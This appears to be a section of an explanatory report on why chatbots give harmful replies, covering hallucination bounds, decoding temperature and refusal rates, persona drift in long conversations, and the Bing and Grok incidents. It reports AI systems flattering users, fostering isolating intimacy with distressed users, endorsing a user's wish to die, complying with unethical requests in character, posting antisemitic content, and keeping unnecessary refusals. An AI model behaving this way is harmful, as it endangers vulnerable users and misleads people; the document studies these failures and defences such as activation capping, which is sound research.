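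It also looped in 51% of answers to the hardest problems and 13% of answers to the easiest. This fits the safe-guess explanation. When the next step of a proof is hard to predict, the model spreads its probability over many possible steps, and restating an earlier fact becomes the most likely choice.

But even a little bad data can make looping worse. In the same paper, Pipis and colleagues trained small models on an artificial task, finding a path through a diagram, in which a model could move forward or go back to the start. In one version, one training example in a thousand went back and forth forever. Once a model trained on that version began a loop, it became more and more certain to continue it. Without those examples, the model's probability of going back stayed roughly constant. A filter that caught most of the looping examples but left one in a thousand would not have prevented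 this.

*Circular Reasoning* (2026) points out that reasoning models can repeat a line of thought, not just exact words, so the standard methods for removing duplicates miss these loops.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models. The test started from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly added the model's most probable next token given only the last two. Pythia-160M ended up repeating a single token forever from 43% of the starting pairs, and GPT-Neo-125M from 5%. Both models learned to predict the next token on the Pile, and they are similar in size, so other details of their design or training must explain the gap. As Vera Zúñiga stresses, a comparison of finished models can't refute an experiment that changed the training data, and behavior with two tokens of context may not apply to ordinary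 writing.

Researchers can therefore test the data and the objective separately, by changing one and keeping the other, but they can't assign each a fixed share of the blame. Changing either one changes how much a model repeats itself. The likelihood objective doesn't favor any particular content, so what counts as a safe guess depends on what people wrote, but the data doesn't determine how much a model will overuse a common phrase.

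For a developer, it matters more whether the training data or the ranking is easier to change. Google could hardly have deleted every "I love you" and "Thanks" from its training emails without damaging the product, but it could easily correct the ranking. With slurs, the data is easier to change, because a chatbot rarely needs them and a filter can find many of them.

### Errors from error-free data

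*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a model trained only on true statements should still produce false ones. This result is the strongest reason to think that clean data isn't always enough.

They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. They then use the language model as a judge of validity. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Half of the judge's test cases come from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random. If err_iiv is the share it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then the share of errors in what the model writes satisfies

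err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text.

To prove this, suppose that the judge wrongly accepts 10% of all possible errors and wrongly rejects true statements that make up 15% of the training text. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so it must write one of them at least 10% of the time. If the model is well calibrated, it also gives about 15% of its probability to rejected statements. Few of these are true, and each has a tiny probability, so most of that 15% must go to errors. In total, the model writes errors nearly 25% of the time. The judge's error rate is the average of 10% and 15%, or 12.5%, which is why the formula doubles it.

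Birthdays fit these conditions well. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know". That makes |V|/|E| about half of one percent. If a birthday isn't in the training data, the model has no pattern to help it tell the true date from the others. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share that appear once is an estimate of how many more never appeared. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, has a simpler version of this result, without questions or the option of saying "I don't know".

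The theorem assumes that there are many more wrong answers than right ones and that the model is close to calibrated. Likelihood training encourages calibration, because a model that gave too much or too little probability to the accepted statements as a group could improve its score by rescaling those probabilities. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated. A perfect copy of the training distribution would also make no errors, but learning one would take an impractical amount of data. The result applies to base models, since post-training can change how well a model's probabilities match reality. *Innovation* (2026) adds that without a further assumption about how probable different facts are, the bound in the earlier paper becomes uninformative once the corpus is large compared with the number of possible statements missing from it.

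Cleaning the data can still help, despite the theorem. Kalai and colleagues expect models to make more errors when the training text contains errors, and they treat such text as a separate cause.

The formula's main term depends on how badly the model distinguishes good statements from bad ones. Insults usually have recognizable features, so replacing "false" with "toxic" in the formula does not imply that a chatbot trained on perfectly polite text must sometimes be rude. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about spelling, which models rarely get wrong because it follows patterns they can learn.

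The bound also depends on the number of acceptable answers. A question about a birthday has two, while the number for "How was your day?" is almost unlimited. If there are as many polite replies as rude ones, |V|/|E| equals 1. The right-hand side of the formula then can't be meaningfully above zero, so the formula allows for a model that is never rude.

An unwanted reply is closer to the birthday case when its harm depends on an arbitrary fact. If a user says that a neighbor went to prison for fraud and asks whether the neighbor is a crook, the answer "Yes, clearly" may be fair comment or slander, depending on whether the claim is true. A model that has never read about the neighbor can only guess, because the wording doesn't reveal whether it is.

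## How does the method of choosing words change what a chatbot says?

Decoding is the step that turns a model's probabilities into words. A developer can change it without changing the model or its training data, and some changes make harmful replies more common. In well-trained chatbots at ordinary settings, the increase is usually a few percentage points at most. It grows at higher settings, and even a tiny increase can matter when a chatbot sends millions of replies.

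### From scores to words

The simplest procedure is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. It doesn't take later tokens into account, so it can miss a more probable sentence. Suppose a model gives "Well" a probability of 0.5 as the first word of a reply and "I" a probability of 0.4. If the most probable next word after "Well" has a probability of 0.3 and the most probable one after "I" has 0.9, greedy decoding produces an opening with a probability of 0.15 and misses one with 0.36. Beam search would find the more probable opening because it extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones.

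Sampling picks tokens at random instead. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares it to throwing a dart at a line divided into pieces, one for each word, where more probable words have longer pieces. Temperature changes the lengths of the pieces. The model first gives each token v a score z(v), and the system turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

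The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature. Lowering T exaggerates the differences between scores, and raising it shrinks them. As T approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to agree with a hateful remark, and only three replies are possible: a polite refusal (score 5), agreement (score 2), and an insult (score 0). For simplicity, each reply counts as a single token.

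| Temperature | Polite refusal | Going along | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| 1.0 | 94.7% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 1.5 | 85.4% | 11.6% | 3.0% |
| 2.0 | 76.6% | 17.1% | 6.3% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 makes the insult almost five times as common, even though the model and its training data stay the same.

Developers often combine temperature with a cutoff. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, so a k of 2 would rule out the insult. But a fixed k works poorly for some sentences, since "The capital of France is" has one good continuation and "For lunch I had" has hundreds. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, adapts by keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9 or 0.95.

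With p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the set in the example contains only the refusal, so the chatbot always refuses. At a temperature of 1.5, the refusal's probability falls to 85.4%, below the cutoff, so the set also includes going along with the request, which happens about 12% of the time. A cutoff that works at one temperature may therefore allow unwanted replies at another, at least if the system applies the temperature before the cutoff.

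### Dull text and strange text

Beam search works well for translation, where the source sentence determines most of the output. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showed that it works badly when a model writes freely. They gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search began a sentence about a scientific study and then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling from all possible next words according to their probabilities produced nonsense about creatures called "Bolivian Cavalleros".

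Training leaves models prone to repetition, and choosing words to produce the most probable text makes this worse. For most of the phrases that Holtzman and colleagues tested, each repetition made another one more probable. The text a model rates as most probable is also not the most humanlike, because people mix predictable words with surprising ones.

Sampling from all the probabilities sometimes picks a word that doesn't fit. The vocabulary includes tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely to come next but together have a noticeable share of the probability. If that share were 2% at every step, about 87% of 100-token replies would contain at least one of them. The model must then continue from the odd word, which can derail the rest of the text. Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling to exclude these tokens, and its output came closest to human text in predictability.

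### How much temperature affects safety

Developers commonly recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled five answers from such models to each harmful request and counted the request as handled safely only if all five answers were safe. For a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the share of requests handled safely fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-k or top-p made little difference.

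The all-or-nothing score doesn't show how much the risk of an unsafe answer varies between requests. At a temperature of 0.6, 48% of this model's answers to a set of disguised harmful requests were safe, and all five answers were safe for 28% of the requests. If every request had carried the same risk, that figure would have been below 3%. The model must therefore have answered some requests safely almost every time and others unsafely almost every time, so random sampling affects the outcome for fewer requests. Greedy decoding was about as safe as sampling at the recommended settings, with 50% safe answers on a larger set of similar requests.

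Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied decoding settings in models with additional safety training. They trained a small classifier to copy a safer model's decisions about which requests to refuse. They then gave reasoning models ordinary training on refusals and helpful answers, and also trained them to predict the classifier's verdict from their own internal numbers before reasoning.

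In two models trained this way, attack success rates generally rose with temperature, and rose sharply above 0.8 on disguised requests. Higher values of k and p had milder effects. The safety training also made a difference. At a temperature of 0.6, it lowered the seven-billion-parameter model's attack success rate on disguised requests from 64.4% to 18.8%.

Ordinary chat models seem less sensitive to how words are chosen. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each temperature of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Another model judged whether each answer refused, partly complied or fully complied. The share of requests that got different verdicts on different tries rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. But full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests this may be because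 the answers were less coherent, not because the models were safer.

Temperature 0 means greedy decoding, which in theory gives the same answer every time, but in practice small rounding differences in the hardware can change which token is ranked most likely. One model, Qwen 2.5, gave five identical answers to only 17.6% of the requests. The judge also sometimes gave different verdicts on identical answers, so the models did not cause all of the 7.8%. The verdicts varied most on requests for copyrighted text, where it is less clear what a model should do, and hardly at all on requests about self-harm.

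Temperature can change individual conversations more than it changes averages. Kong and Lin (2026), in *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, ran 245 simulated social interactions in which a model had goals to achieve. When they switched between mid-range temperatures, 16% to 17% of the individual goals changed from achieved to missed or the reverse, but the average score stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 at temperatures from 0.5 to 1. Some of those outcomes would probably also change between two runs at the same temperature.

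Post-training helps to explain why decoding has a limited effect on average. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured a model's effective number of choices per token:

B = exp(H/N)

H is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of the model's output, and N is its length in tokens. If a model always chooses between four equally likely tokens, B is 4. Post-training typically cut B to between a half and a fifth of its earlier value, and at the start of a reply B sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2. In the three-reply example, B is about 1.3 at temperature 1. When there are so few likely tokens to choose from, the decoding method has less effect on the reply.

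### Protecting refusals at high temperatures

Developers sometimes want a high temperature because it makes stories and other creative writing more varied. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to keep that variety without losing refusals. The system starts each reply with greedy decoding and compares the first few tokens with a list of typical openings for a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I". If the tokens match, the system finishes the reply greedily and sends it. As soon as they stop matching, it discards them and starts again from the user's message at the high temperature.

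A few tokens are usually enough because refusals start so similarly. On one set of harmful requests, 87 of Qwen 2.5's 91 greedy refusals began with those words. The check added 2% to 4% to the typical response time for requests the models did not refuse.

The researchers tested seven models with 2,650 requests, about half of which a model should refuse. They measured how often each model, when sampling, still refused the requests it had refused under greedy decoding. The table averages the results over the seven models and three sets of requests.

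| Temperature | Refusals kept, ordinary sampling | Refusals kept, refusal-gated decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 96.8% | 98.6% |
| 1.5 | 95.1% | 98.3% |
| 2.0 | 91.9% | 98.3% |

At temperature 1, the high end of ordinary use, sampling lost about 3% of refusals. This figure somewhat overstates the harm, because it includes the refusals lost through sampling but not those gained. On average, models using greedy decoding refused 87.7% of the requests they should refuse, and models using ordinary sampling at temperature 2 refused 84.8%. Part of that drop came from garbled answers, which were counted as failures to refuse.

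Howard and colleagues also checked requests that the models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At temperature 2, between 0.7% and 1.4% of the sampled answers to these requests were harmful.

Refusal-gated decoding preserves only the refusals that a model would make under greedy decoding, so it adds no protection against harmful requests that the model would comply with that way. It also preserves unnecessary refusals. At temperature 2, the share of harmless requests that models answered was up to 8 percentage points lower with this method than with ordinary sampling. The method also does not prevent insults or flattery in replies that are not refusals.

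### Rare replies add up

A developer with millions of users has to care about very rare replies. If one reply in 100,000 is bad, a million replies will contain about ten bad ones, but a test of 1,000 replies has only about a 1% chance of including any.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give a general formula for the chance of at least one bad reply in n queries:

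1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ)

Each p is the chance that one query gets a bad reply. If a million queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of a bad reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is 99.995%.

A few queries often carry most of the risk. Jones and colleagues found that the highest risk in a set of queries grows predictably as the set gets larger, so a developer can estimate the highest risk in a large set from a small test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous requests were within a factor of ten of the true value.

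Whether a lower temperature would help also depends on how the risk is spread across queries. Suppose every query has a one in 100,000 chance of getting an insult. Lowering the temperature would make insults much rarer, and greedy decoding would eliminate them. Now suppose instead that one query in 100,000 has an insult as its most probable reply and the rest are safe. The overall rate is about the same, but greedy decoding would produce the insult every time that query was asked. The developer would have to find the query and change the model's response to it, or check replies before sending them, as Welbl and colleagues did.

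### Does decoding only reveal what the model has learned?

A supporter of filtering could argue that decoding can only bring out what the model learned from its data, so it is not a separate cause of bad replies. On this view, a model that had never learned to insult people would not do so at any temperature.

Decoding works with the scores that training produced, but the temperature formula never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Every possible sentence therefore has some chance of appearing, including sentences unlike anything in the training data. Some of that probability is error. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) illustrates this with older models that counted how often each word followed the previous few. Their developers gave a little probability to words with a count of zero, because a single unexpected word would otherwise make the model's measured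 error infinite. Sampling from these models then produces nonsense, because one unseen word creates a phrase for which the model has no counts. The likelihood objective puts similar pressure on modern models, since it penalizes them heavily for ruling out a word that does appear.

Discarding tokens below a probability threshold can remove this kind of error. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that such a cutoff can guarantee that every sampled token has some true chance of coming next. The guarantee covers only what people might write, and people do write insults, so an insult can pass the cutoff.

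Changing the decoding method alone changes how often a bad reply appears, and the size of the effect depends on the scores the replies start with. If better training lowered the insult's score in the three-reply example from 0 to −10, the insult would appear about 0.3 times in a million replies at temperature 1 and 40 times in a million at 1.5. The better model is far safer at either temperature, but the higher temperature multiplies its risk by more than 100, compared with less than five in the original example. A developer who has made bad replies very rare through filtering or post-training could therefore lose much of that benefit by carelessly raising the temperature.

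Lowering the temperature makes the most probable reply even more likely, even when that reply is unwanted. Suppose a user says something unfair about a neighbor, and the model gives agreement a score of 3 and polite disagreement a score of 2. The chatbot agrees 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and every time under greedy decoding. Google's email prototype had this problem when it suggested "I love you" to people at work. Lowering the temperature helps when the unwanted reply is improbable, but when it is the most probable reply, the developer has to change the scores.

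## How can a conversation bring out replies that a model would not give at its start?

A model's input includes the whole conversation so far, so each reply a chatbot writes affects the next one. If random sampling produces a snide joke on the third turn, the model then continues a conversation in which the chatbot makes snide jokes.

As a simplified example, suppose a model has learned from two kinds of conversation, ones in which an adviser helps someone and ones in which two friends run other people down. At first, a chat looks 99% likely to be the first kind. Then the user sneers at a neighbor and the chatbot joins in. If such an exchange is five times as common between gossiping friends as it is with an adviser, the odds that the chat is gossip rise from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of about 5%. The probability rises to 20% after a second such exchange and 56% after a third. Models don't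 carry out this calculation explicitly, but a model trained to predict text is most accurate when its predictions shift in roughly this way.

Post-training makes the adviser far more likely at the start. If the odds of gossip began at one to a million, it would take nine such exchanges instead of three for gossip to become the more likely kind. The odds would fall again if the chatbot politely disagreed, so its first few replies matter a lot.

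### Agreeing with offensive messages

Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, measured how often people and chatbots side with offensive comments. They collected 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019, choosing half of them because a classifier rated the last comment offensive. DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit threads, and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, then each added a reply to every thread. Five paid workers read each thread and judged which comments were offensive and which agreed with earlier ones.

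People agreed in 41.6% of their replies to offensive comments and 12.9% of their replies to other comments. Both models were also almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one. Baheti and colleagues suspect that Reddit users who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't answer it, so the replies come mainly from people who share the view. The workers often disagreed about whether a reply agreed with a comment, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But an automated analysis of 5 million threads also found that people were about three times as likely to agree with offensive comments as with inoffensive ones.

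A toxicity filter can't catch a reply such as "I agree" if it checks the reply alone. A filter that deletes the whole thread removes the reply too, but only if it recognizes the comment above as offensive. DialoGPT's developers used this kind of filter, deleting threads that contained offensive phrases. It seems to have reduced swearing, since only 6 of DialoGPT's 179 offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 154 of GPT-3's 389, although the two models differ in other ways too. DialoGPT's replies still included insults without profanity and agreement with offensive comments.

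Baheti and colleagues then trained DialoGPT further on replies that a classifier had labeled as inoffensive, which amounts to filtering at a later stage. They tested several chatbots on 500 threads ending in an offensive comment and used classifiers to score the replies. One of the chatbots was Blender, a Facebook chatbot trained further on polite conversations.

| Chatbot | Offensive replies | Replies that agreed |
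|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.0% | 18.6% |
| DialoGPT | 29.6% | 13.8% |
| DialoGPT, further trained on inoffensive replies | 16.0% | 18.4% |
| DialoGPT, further trained on inoffensive and neutral replies | 18.2% | 9.0% |
| Blender | 19.6% | 24.2% |

Training on inoffensive replies nearly halved offensive replies, but agreement rose, though by so little that some of the rise could be chance. Agreement fell when the researchers also required the training replies to be neutral toward the comment before them. So selecting data can reduce agreement, provided each reply is judged together with the comment it answers.

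Detecting agreement is harder than spotting insults. The best classifier for agreement and disagreement was not very accurate, and when two people checked 250 of the threads, they found a smaller improvement: agreement fell from 21.2% to 17.2%. They rated Blender the least offensive of the four chatbots but also the most likely to agree. It often began its replies to offensive comments with "I know right?"

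### Measuring drift away from the assistant

These chatbots had little of the post-training that gives a modern assistant a consistent character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how well that character lasts in Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

They first had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and answer 240 questions as each one under five different instructions. They recorded the model's activations, or internal numbers, and averaged them for each character. They did the same for the model's ordinary replies as an assistant. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

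v = (average for the ordinary assistant) − (average over all the played characters)

To locate a new reply, they average its activations and calculate how far that average extends in the direction v. A high value means the model is working much as it does when it is an ordinary assistant, and a low value means it is closer to playing another character. The axis also roughly matches the direction in which the characters differ most. Evaluators and consultants are near the assistant's end, and bards and ghosts are at the other.

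The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant's end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI. This happened in all three tested models, whichever AI model played the user.

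To find out why, Lu and colleagues analyzed 15,000 of the simulated users' messages. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model near the assistant end of the axis. Emotional confessions moved it away, as did demands that it describe its own experience and requests to write in a particular author's voice. One possible explanation is that a coding question calls for a consultant's answer, while a friend or lover more often answers a confession. The axis seems to come partly from pretraining, because pushing two base models toward its assistant end made them describe themselves more often as helpful professionals. If so, the other characters come from pretraining too, and much of the text models learn them from, such as poems, novels and personal letters, is not toxic.

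The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than where the model was before. This counts against the simplest version of the gossip example, in which every exchange has equal weight. But the user writes the latest message in response to what the chatbot wrote earlier. A chatbot that promises to always be there may encourage the user to confide more, and the next confession then moves the model further. The build-up may therefore happen largely through the user's messages.

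The change can also be reversed. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it complied with unethical requests. After the user asked several ordinary how-to questions, its position returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated attempts.

### Does drift lead to harm?

A model can move away from its usual character without giving harmful answers. Lu and colleagues tested how closely the two are related by assigning a role in the first turn and asking a harmful question in the second, using 2,750 openings and 440 questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. Position on the axis accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation between openings. Replies near the assistant's end were very rarely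 followed by harmful ones. The choice of character also mattered, as demons gave more harmful answers than angels although both were about equally far from the assistant.

Their transcripts of longer conversations come closer to unwanted intimacy. When a simulated user confided a traumatic experience and withdrew from other people, Qwen replied gently, "I will be with you forever", and did not encourage the user to talk to anyone else. Llama began another conversation cautiously but eventually endorsed, also in a gentle tone, a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

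To limit drift, the researchers tried a method called activation capping, which changes the activations h at several layers of the model while it writes:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length one, h·v is the current position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula moves a position of 2 up to 5 and leaves a position of 8 unchanged. The researchers set τ at about the average position of the ordinary assistant.

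In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play a harmful character. It did not lower scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, emotional intelligence and following instructions. This is a large effect for a method that requires no retraining, but such prompts had succeeded at least 65% of the time, so more than a quarter would still succeed. The researchers also chose the settings using these same tests, so the results may somewhat overstate how well capping works.

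There is less evidence that capping helps with gradual drift. When Lu and colleagues replayed a few of the worst conversations with the same user messages, the capped models suggested contact with other people and recognized signs of distress. The researchers did not test any leading commercial models, and real users may behave differently from simulated ones. Capping also requires access to a model's activations, so only someone who runs the model can use it.

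### Real chats that start well

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for chatbots, such as not claiming to have feelings, not giving unsolicited praise and not offering themselves as a substitute for human company. They then searched a public archive of real users' conversations with ChatGPT for chats of two to five turns in which the first reply followed all the rules but a later reply broke at least one. The archive excludes chats flagged as toxic, so the chats they found had already passed a toxicity filter.

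The search found 229 such chats. For each user message in them, the researchers gave 16 newer models the chat up to that message and had another model judge the replies. Each of the 728 checks covered one rule in one chat, and a model failed a check if any of its replies broke the rule.

xAI's Grok 4.7 did best, failing 20.1% of these checks, compared with 13.8% in a separate test of replies to opening messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was second, with failure rates of 24.0% and 19.2%. All 15 models given both tests broke at least one rule in a larger share of the chats than of the replies to opening messages.

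This doesn't establish that later replies are riskier, because longer chats give a model more chances to fail. If Grok 4.7 had an independent 13.8% chance of breaking a rule in each reply, it would fail about 26% of checks that covered just two replies, which is more than it actually failed. But replies within a real chat are not independent, and the two tests used different conversations, so later replies could still be riskier. ChatGPT wrote the earlier replies in each chat, so the test leaves out any drift that a model's own replies might have caused. Huang and colleagues also picked chats that had gone wrong, so we can't use their results to estimate how often ordinary chats go wrong.

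The test is more informative when used to compare models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th on the longer chats. They dropped mostly because they used flattery and artificially human speech much more often in the longer chats, which a developer who tested only first replies would have missed.

### Two models in conversation

When one model talks to another, no human steers the conversation. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, such as social policy. First, each model debated a copy of itself. Ko and Geiping converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers, with similar replies getting similar lists, and removed the part that depended only on the topic.

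The debates began in much the same way, but each model gradually settled into its own style. Ko and Geiping call these end points attractor states, after the states that physical systems tend to settle into. The styles also emerged when the researchers assigned no opposing sides, and a few repeated runs ended similarly.

They then paired different models and calculated how far each had moved toward its partner:

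α = (m − s) · (p − s) / |p − s|²

Here s and p are where the model and its partner end up when each debates itself, and m is where the model ends up when the two debate each other. An α of 0 means the model did not move toward its partner, and an α of 1 means it moved all the way. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27, so some models shift toward their partner much more than others. On average, paired models finished 24% closer together than their separate debates would suggest. They also moved a long way in directions unrelated to their partner, so imitation explains only part of the change.

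Particular habits also spread between models. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more. Models paired with Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 became more flattering. Training on user ratings may make a model prone to flattery, but these results suggest that a conversation can then spread it to other models.

Ko and Geiping also describe an earlier observation by Anthropic. When two copies of its Claude Opus 4 model talked freely, at least 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. A proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth, which would have built up without any toxic text in the conversation.

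But the models' opinions did not grow steadily more extreme. The researchers tracked these opinions by having the models fill in a questionnaire about the topic after each turn of the debates. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward neutral positions, while Grok kept a strong one. A long conversation can therefore greatly change a model's manner without making its opinions more extreme.

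### Drift that levels off or reverses

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift usually stops growing. They gave three open models long tasks, such as rewriting a passage under fixed rules while the user kept asking for changes that conflicted with those rules. At each turn, they measured D, the difference between the model's probabilities for the next words and those of GPT-4.1, which followed the original goal more reliably. They then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

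change in D = a + bD

If b is negative, D tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below, so it settles around that value. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a value of about 20.4.

This is good evidence against endless growth over the eight turns of that task, but weaker evidence that something pulls the model back. If D varied randomly around a fixed average, independently of earlier turns, b would be close to −1, and most of the fitted values were not far from that. Such variation would also fit Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest message matters most.

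In a second task, the models played customers with a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. Restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the average D by 6% to 12%. Scores from another model, which judged how well the replies fitted the goal, rose by 16% to 27%.

*Drift No More?* measures whether a model sticks to a task, not whether its replies are safe. A model's drift can level off while its replies are still unacceptable, as when a chatbot keeps promising a lonely user eternal companionship.

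Reminders help in newer models too. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations in which models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 played students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Over 28 turns, the students' symptoms tended to fade. A brief reminder to stay in character reduced this drift by 22% to 27%, and repeating the whole character description reduced it by 35% to 38%. The best method, which reduced it by 87%, used a second model to compare recent behavior with the start of the conversation and write a specific correction. Waiting until drift appeared worked no better than sending reminders on a schedule. The researchers had assigned these characters, so the same corrections may work differently on an assistant's own character.

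Drift can also make a chatbot milder. For *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) told three models to be sarcastic, or cold and impersonal, and also tested them without such instructions. Each model went through 100 scripted conversations of 100 turns under each condition, and another model rated the 90,000 replies on seven-point scales. The table gives the change over 100 turns.

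| Model | Inappropriate language, sarcastic version | Empathic language, cold version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.91 | +0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | −3.00 | +0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | +0.48 |

Two of the models lost most of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of it. All three moved toward their usual behavior, so drift can make replies more civil when a conversation starts with harsh instructions. The sarcasm faded faster in conversations about health and money than in ones about entertainment.

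The cold version is less reassuring, because a user who wants an impersonal tool would find the chatbot gradually becoming warmer and more humanlike despite instructions to the contrary. Whether drift is welcome therefore depends on where the conversation started and how the model usually behaves. The scripted users never reacted to what the chatbot wrote, so the experiment excluded the feedback between the user and the chatbot that may have moved Qwen and Llama away from their usual character.

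### Two public failures

In February 2023, Microsoft began testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine. According to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of the chatbot's early failures, a New York Times reporter discussed psychology with it and asked about its inner desires. It told him it loved him and wrote, "You're married, but you love me."

In a post about the Bing chatbot's first week, Microsoft blamed problems on long sessions of 15 or more questions. It said these sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the chatbot sometimes reflected the tone of what people asked. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* quotes the post.

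The company then limited conversations to five turns per session and 50 per day, as it announced in *The new Bing & Edge*. After five turns, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier text from the model's input. Most users lost little, since only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Five days later, Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* reported that Microsoft was loosening the limits.

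Clearing the conversation leaves the model and its training data unchanged, so the remedy fits Microsoft's explanation. But Microsoft did not publish a comparison of replies before and after the change. A limit on length would do little about a single message that provokes a bad reply.

The second case involved Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers people in public threads on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update late on the evening of July 7 had added old instructions to Grok's input, where they stayed for 16 hours. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human.

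xAI reported that it had found the harmful lines by experimenting with the instructions. It concluded that they had led Grok to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM quotes another part of the statement, in which xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". Musk gave a similar account, describing Grok as "too compliant to user prompts", as PolitiFact reports.

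The timing supports xAI's account, since the worst posts came within a day of the update. But the company had an interest in presenting the failure as a mistake in a few lines of text, and it did not publish its test results. According to Engadget, some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, so the posts Grok was reading can't explain everything.

The explanation also does not rule out the training data as a partial cause. The instructions did not teach Grok to write extremist posts, so the model must already have been able to. Stricter filtering might have made those posts rarer or less fluent, but it probably would not have prevented them. Even the most strictly filtered model that Welbl and colleagues tested often continued toxic prompts with toxic text, without being instructed to match their tone.

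A few days later, xAI described a related problem (quoted in Willison, 2025). When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web. The search picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", which led to what xAI called "undesirable results". The meme had grown out of the July 8 posts and was only days old, so a filter on the training data could not have removed it.

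## How do user ratings and product goals produce flattery and unwanted intimacy?

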